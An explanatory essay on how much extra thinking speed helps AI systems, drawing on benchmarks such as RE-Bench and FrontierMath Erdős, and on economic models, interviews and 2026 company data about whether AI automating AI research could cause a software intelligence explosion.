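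People have generally made better use of long periods than AI agents have. In RE-Bench, a test that METR published in November 2024, AI agents and human experts worked on open-ended problems in machine-learning research. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

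The models of 2024 are far behind today's, but the general pattern may have lasted. In July 2026, METR (2026) still said that agents' scores levelled off sooner than people's on most tasks, though it noted that this could change. Qiuyang Mang and colleagues tested recent agents on a two-week programming contest from 2022. Their essay *Humans don't just sample* reports that the agents stopped improving within 24 hours, while the best human contestants kept improving for the full two weeks.

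Mang and colleagues wanted to know whether agents learn from their earlier attempts or merely make more of them. Suppose a contestant makes k equally good attempts and submits the best, while an opponent makes only one. The best of all k + 1 attempts belongs to the contestant with probability k/(k + 1), which is odds of k to 1. In Elo points, the advantage is

400 × log₁₀(k)

or 120 points for each doubling. A contestant who gains no more than this has shown no sign of learning from experience. The calculation is generous to repeated attempts, because it assumes that the contestant can tell which one is best.

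Low scores can also result from a tester's limit on tokens. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time the task takes a person. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the number of tokens rose with the time a person takes. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, even when the model might have finished them with more tokens.

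### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Results on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, show that a better model can solve more than older ones can with repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that the models of 2025 would solve at most about 70% of the problems, however many times they were run. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, a later model scored 87% on the first three of the four levels. Epoch had corrected the problems by then, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

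A newer test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), uses 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized and that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. More time should be especially useful here, because a failed attempt wastes only effort and nobody can mistake a wrong proof for a right one.

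Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it resolved three more.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
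| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Conjecture 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Astra first disproved it during the main test, where a mistake about prices gave the model nearly twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom left the disproof out of the official score because it cost $405.

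Larger budgets clearly helped, since each of the last three conjectures in the table cost at least $300 to resolve. But the returns diminished sharply. The main test cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each conjecture resolved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total for all attempts at over $220,000, so the three additional results cost roughly $67,000 each. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures resolved none of them. Luck also mattered, because the cost of resolving conjecture 74 varied almost sixfold.

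A faster model would not have scored higher under the same budget. Astra's successful runs in the main test cost about $15 an hour, so its failed runs reached the spending limit well before 72 hours were up. If it had run ten times faster at the same price per token, it would only have reached the limit sooner. Requiring proofs in Lean may also hide some mathematical ability. When people translated an earlier 18-page proof by an OpenAI model into Lean, the translation was 1.2 million lines long.

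The failed attempts didn't show that the remaining conjectures were out of reach. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The list doesn't separate the effect of longer runs from that of better models.

### Checkable answers, accumulating errors and chance

Extra time substitutes best for insight when a mind can recognise a right answer more easily than it can find one, as with Lean proofs and programs that have thorough tests. It helps even more if the mind can check each part separately. Suppose a proof needs five ideas, each hidden among 1,000 plausible ones. If the mind can check only the finished proof, there are 10¹⁵ combinations to try, and a mind a million times faster than a person would need as long to try them all as a person would need for a billion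 tries. If it can check each idea separately, 5,000 tries are enough, which even an ordinary person might manage. Choosing a worthwhile question has no such check, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that in much of mathematics this is the harder part.

On long tasks without reliable checks, however, errors accumulate. *Agent economics* (2026) summarizes a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which an agent has the same chance of failure at every step. If it completes a one-hour task half the time, it completes a two-hour task 25% of the time and a four-hour task about 6% of the time. *On economics of A(S)I agents* uses a model in which success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. In both models, an agent that works 1,000 times faster but no more carefully is just as likely to fail a given task, and its mistakes come 1,000 times sooner.

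A fast mind could spend some of its extra time checking its work. With a 1% chance of error per step, it would complete a 100-step task without error 37% of the time. If it caught and corrected nine errors in ten, it would succeed 90% of the time, and it would still be fast even if checking halved its speed. But it can catch only the errors it is able to notice. If it misunderstands the task, it may approve the same mistake every time it checks.

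Hidden information and chance limit every player. In Fog of War chess, players see only the parts of the board that their own pieces can reach. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) matched a program called Obscuro against copies of itself with half the time, over 10,000 games at each setting. The program with more time scored 56.4% when it had an eighth of a second per move, but only 52.3% when it had 16 seconds. The gains from all eight doublings, a 256-fold increase in time, add up to about 240 Elo points, while Stockfish gained 393 in ordinary chess from eight times the time. Hidden information probably explains only part of this difference, since the programs and starting speeds also differ.

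Pure chance sets a firmer limit. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, always betting on heads wins 60% of the time, and no amount of thought can improve on that. A mind could do better only with more information, such as measurements of how each toss begins, and it would have to wait for the toss to get them.

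## Whether faster thinking would make AI improve faster

A fast mind could also do research on AI. Unlike other uses of speed, this work produces a better AI, which could then do the next round of research sooner or better. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

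In today's version of the idea, AI systems look for better algorithms for training and running AI models. Better algorithms yield a more capable model from the same chips, or let the same chips run more copies of it, and those models continue the search. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Good's explosion might not follow even if AI could do all the research. Progress slows if each improvement raises the difficulty of the next one more than it raises research capacity. They call progress a "self-sustaining acceleration" only if it keeps speeding up without more people or chips.

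### Fast researchers and many researchers

Extra research capacity can come from more copies of an AI or from faster ones. Suppose an improvement takes 20 rounds of work, each with two days of thought and a one-day experiment. Each round depends on the result of the one before, so the work takes 60 days. A thousand copies could consider more ideas in every round, but each round would still last three days. A researcher who thought 100 times faster would need about half an hour of thought per round and would finish in just over 20 days.

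A simple formula expresses the difference:

output = speed × copies^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among workers. If λ is 1, a thousand copies do a thousand times as much as one, and if λ is 0, the extra copies add nothing. If λ is 0.5, 10,000 copies at human speed produce 100 times as much research as one copy at that speed. A hundred copies at 100 times human speed produce 1,000 times as much, although both groups do the same total amount of thinking.

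On today's hardware, however, running each copy faster reduces a chip's total output. When Shan and colleagues raised each user's speed about tenfold, a GPU's total output fell about thirtyfold, so the same chips could run only about one three-hundredth as many copies. By the formula, the added speed is worth the loss of copies only if λ is below about 0.4, or below two-thirds under Steinhardt's more favourable rule.

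Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use λ = 0.6, but say they know of no good evidence for the figure. They imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This puts 900 times as much thinking into the research. They give thinking and computing power equal weight and hold computing power fixed, so the speed of progress rises only with the square root of effective research labour. Having 30 times as many researchers then makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while having researchers think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. The table applies the same formula to other ways of splitting the 900 between number of copies and speed.

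| What replaces each researcher | Speedup of software progress |
|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | 7.7 |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 15 |
| 1 copy at 900 times human speed | 30 |

### A ceiling on parallel work

If λ is constant, each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He argues that only a limited amount of research effort can be useful at any moment, but he doesn't propose a value for λ.

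His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so more engineers could be useful. Better tools raise the ceiling, and what happens after automation depends on how quickly they raise it. If the ceiling rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual forecasts don't change. If it rises somewhat more slowly, the explosion comes later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

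Trammell expects switching from human to AI researchers to raise the ceiling a great deal at once, because copies of a model can share code and results without years of training. But the copies also have the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

Making each researcher faster avoids most of this coordination problem, but it doesn't shorten the experiments. Training an AI requires a long series of calculations done in order, and extra chips can speed these up only to a point. To test how much this matters, Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their forecasting model in which training time has to halve whenever progress becomes twice as fast. The AI researchers manage this by using some of their improvements to speed up training instead of increasing ability. The forecasts hardly changed,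 but Davidson and Houlden assumed that such a trade is always possible.

### Why experiments might limit the pace

Researchers usually can't tell whether a new algorithm will work until they train a model with it, which takes computing power. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models. If a company had unlimited researchers but no more chips, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

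Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with an equation that economists use for factories, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power for experiments, and L is research labour, each set to 1 at today's level. The weight α is 0.5 if both inputs matter equally. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, the rule Davidson and Houlden use. Progress then has no ceiling. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits the result.

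If K stays at 1 while L grows without bound, L^ρ shrinks towards zero because ρ is negative, and Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). This limit is 2⁵, or 32, at ρ = −0.2 and 2^2.5, or just under 6, at ρ = −0.4. Y stays below the limit however many AI researchers there are and however fast they think.

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the research labour | With 900 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 30 | No ceiling |
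| −0.1 | 3.0 | 17 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, and concluded that an acceleration driven by software alone would soon fade. Other economic estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings from about 2 to 100. Forethought thinks the value for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

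The case for a value near zero depends partly on what counts as the scarce input. Researchers need computing power only to run experiments. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the loop increases both inputs. Sceptics answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are really informative, and that the number of these is fixed. But over the past decade the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, so such experiments became scarcer while algorithms kept improving.

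That history doesn't fully refute the sceptics' argument, because some methods work only in large models. One researcher whom Forethought interviewed doubted that training on human feedback, a standard way to make models more helpful, would have improved GPT-2, though it worked on GPT-3. Experiments on small models would have led people to reject the method.

The factory estimates are also a poor guide to such a large change. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and always through adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster. Forecasting automated AI research means extrapolating to ratios hundreds or thousands of times larger. This is a good reason to distrust the estimate of −0.4, but it doesn't show that the true value is higher.

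Speed might change ρ. Economists find values closer to zero over long periods, perhaps because firms gradually invent methods that suit a new mix of labour and equipment. Forethought suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, rather than the years or decades people take. But they would still have to test the new methods, which would use some of the same scarce computing power.

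Forethought also considers any ceiling below 10 implausible, because researchers with unlimited thought could design better experiments, run them on a smaller scale, stop them once the answer was clear, and make every part of the system more efficient. This is an informed judgement, not a measurement. Overall, Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training computation within a year.

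### Interviews and a simulation

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports how five current or former employees of leading AI companies responded in March 2024 to the scenario of 30 copies at 30 times human speed. They thought overall AI progress might become 2 to 20 times faster. Most said the main obstacle was the time experiments take to run, and one said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. The five expected bigger gains in small experiments, where writing the code takes most of the effort.

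Their answers depended on the form of the question. According to Davidson and Houlden, the five estimates of the total speedup had a geometric mean of 5. When the same people estimated each source of improvement separately, the average rose to 14. They also assumed that the company's computing power would keep growing at its usual rate, so their range can't be compared directly with the CES ceilings, which hold it fixed. Forethought found all five people through its own professional contacts and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

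Davidson and Houlden used these interviews and other evidence to simulate what would happen after AI took over the research. They ran the simulation many times, drawing values from the following ranges.

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speedup of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
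| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates | 11 years |

After the immediate speedup, progress accelerates further if r is above 1, because each doubling of software then takes less time than the one before, whereas doublings get longer if r is below 1. Specifically, each doubling takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the previous one, where p is the combined effect of λ and the weight of labour. The median value of p is 0.3. Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls steadily as software approaches its limits.

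In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates fitted into one year. In about 20%, at least ten years did. The pair think thirty years of progress in one year is out of reach without a radically new approach to AI. They hold computing power fixed, which makes their estimates conservative, but they also assume ρ = 0 and no pauses for safety checks or legal review, which raises the estimates.

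If every input takes its median value, most of the gain comes from the immediate speedup and little from the loop. Software at first doubles every 11 days, compared with every three months before automation. The doubling time falls to just under 10 days after eight doublings, then lengthens again as r drops below 1. Over the year, software doubles about 26 times, which Davidson and Houlden would count as a little over three years of overall progress. At its initial pace, it would have doubled 32 times. The loop adds much more when r starts well above 1 and the limits are far away.

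The data don't show whether r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden start from a measured value of 1.4 for image-recognition software. They raise it to 4 because better algorithms also make AI researchers more capable, and then reduce it to 1.2, mainly because the supply of chips would be fixed and easy improvements would run out. These adjustments are far larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1.

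They also estimate how far the acceleration could go, using a guess by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He guesses that six years' worth of progress might turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed. The loop would then multiply the number of researchers by 1,000 but their speed by only 4, so λ would matter more as the loop continued.

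### Three imaginary companies

It is hard to imagine what researchers who think 50 times faster than people could achieve. Greenblatt and Eli Lifland tried to make it easier in 2025 by considering slower researchers instead. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares an ordinary AI company of the near future with two imaginary companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
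|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at today's median | Mixed | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's figures describe one calendar year as its AI researchers would experience it. Because they think 50 times faster than people, the year feels like 50 years to them, and 10 million chips seem to do only as much work as 200,000 would.

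Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. They argue that if fewer, slower and weaker researchers would achieve so much less with the same computing power, then more, faster and better researchers should achieve correspondingly more. AutomatedCorp should therefore progress at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks that limited computing power would prevent this has to explain why worse researchers would slow SlowCorp down so much more than better ones would speed AutomatedCorp up.

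One explanation is that a real company has already matched its staff to its chips. Similarly, a farmer would grow much less wheat with a hundredth of the usual water, but little more with a hundred times as much. A commenter on the essay pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher but must use them with methods designed for about 2,500 per researcher. If the whole industry had developed under SlowCorp's conditions, it would have automated more of its experiments and found much faster ways to train models. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less than Greenblatt and Lifland suppose, and AutomatedCorp's advantage would also be smaller than they suppose.

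Greenblatt and Lifland anticipated part of this objection. The computing power available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, so they doubt that today's balance of staff and chips is special. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. NormalCorp would look to the aliens much as AutomatedCorp looks to us, and the aliens could use the same argument to predict, wrongly, that human speed would hardly help. The comparison is a good reply to anyone certain that extra speed would be wasted. But it doesn't establish the factor of 20, because people could still be near the point where more thinking stops helping.

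Other commenters doubted that so many researchers could work together, because 1,000 groups might each find the same 20 insights. The essay already allows for this by making SlowCorp's staff only 5 times smaller than NormalCorp's, while AutomatedCorp's is 50 times larger. In a reply, its author used λ = 0.4, about the harshest value he had heard of. Having 50 times as many workers would then help only about as much as a fivefold increase in speed, but AutomatedCorp's researchers would also be 50 times faster.

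### The dispute over AI 2027

In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. It estimates that progress would become 5 times faster once AI could match the best human coders, and then 25, 250 and 2,000 times faster at later milestones. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that such speedups would require AI to excel at almost every part of building better models.

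In the discussion that followed, the critic supposed that AI research consists of 200 activities, and that AI becomes far better than people at most of them but doesn't help with ten. If those ten make up 1% of the work, then by Amdahl's law the research can go at most 100 times faster.

A commenter replied that the example left out speed. The AI researchers in the scenario are at least as good as the best people at every part of the job, and they think 30 times faster. Even if they were no better than people at the ten difficult activities and couldn't divide them among copies, they would finish them in a thirtieth of the time. This would raise the limit from 100 times to 3,000. On this view, once AI can do all the thinking, waiting is the only bottleneck left, and the dispute is again about computing power.

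The critic accepted much of this but doubted that AI would become competent at everything so soon. If AI were bad at choosing experiments, for example, many fast AI researchers would only choose bad experiments faster. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic admitted misreading the definition of a superhuman AI researcher, but still found the largest speedups hard to accept. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one defender of the scenario maintained that its analysis already allowed for bottlenecks, though with great uncertainty. Even the commenter who had raised the limit to 3,000 thought the scenario's speedups were too high.

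By the end, the two sides disagreed more about how long it would take to get from an excellent AI coder to an AI that could do the whole job than they did about Amdahl's law.

### Evidence from 2026

Most evidence about how much AI has sped up AI companies' research comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI says that experiments that used to run overnight can now go through several rounds in a day. One would expect this kind of gain from faster AI rather than from more copies of it, since each round can build on the last. But the gain shortens a project only if researchers learn as much from the later rounds as from the earlier ones.

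OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. These figures measure OpenAI's use of the agents but don't show how much sooner it gets results.

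Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports similar changes at the company, whose engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for the 2025 models.

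In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Yet it found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. The two findings are compatible, because even if that 26% had taken no time at all, Amdahl's law would make the whole only 1.35 times as fast. (This treats a share of the work as a share of the time, and ignores any help that Claude gives with the rest.)

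METR, which evaluates AI systems, based a test on a public contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that METR then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low branches. If the comparison holds, faster agents would make the easy improvements sooner but still couldn't make the harder ones.

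Cunningham and colleagues combine the available figures to estimate whether the loop can yet sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges the results of many tests into one score. The loop is self-sustaining if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × research gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources companies spend on improving algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last number at 6.5, which is how many index points are gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. For the product to reach 1, each index point has to raise research productivity by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

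The best available estimate of the actual gain is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% a point, which makes the product a little under 0.6. The gain would have needed to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it is self-reported, and a broader METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

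But the conclusion is sensitive to the other figures. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If so, and if research resources have still tripled each year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% a point. A true fourfold gain would then sustain the loop, but a twofold gain, at about 4% a point, would not.

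Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, but they warn that an acceleration might be brief. For example, if AI could improve only one of two processes that each use half the computing power for training, Amdahl's law would limit the gain in efficiency to a factor of two. Progress might also be confined to work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. Two of the group write in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that the evidence for such limits isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

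### Separating speed, copies and computing power

Watching how fast AI improves won't settle the question. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a threshold for a self-sustaining loop and concludes that a system could cross it before anyone saw progress accelerate. Progress could also be rapid without the loop, for example if companies bought more chips. A better test would be to change one input to AI research at a time and measure the effect on progress.

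Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT contest, for a fixed period. The results would give an estimate of λ and show whether extra agents add almost nothing beyond a certain number. With a fast version of a model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, researchers could also measure the value of speed by comparing the effect of using ten times as many agents with that of running the original number about ten times faster.

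Measuring ρ would take a more extreme test. With ten times the research labour and the same computing power, the CES formula predicts progress 3.2 times faster at ρ = 0 and 2.4 times faster at ρ = −0.4, which may be too close to tell apart. If researchers also cut the computing power for experiments to a hundredth, progress would fall to 32% of its original pace at ρ = 0, 10% at ρ = −0.2, and 5% at ρ = −0.4. A small model like NanoGPT might give a misleading answer, since some methods work only at large scale, so an AI company would have to repeat the test on larger models.

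A company could test the 15% threshold directly by randomly assigning some of its research teams a new model and others the previous one. Claude Opus 4.8 and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, differ by just one index point. Detecting a 15% difference in research output would take many teams, and the company would have to count finished improvements rather than lines of code or the researchers' own estimates of their speedup.
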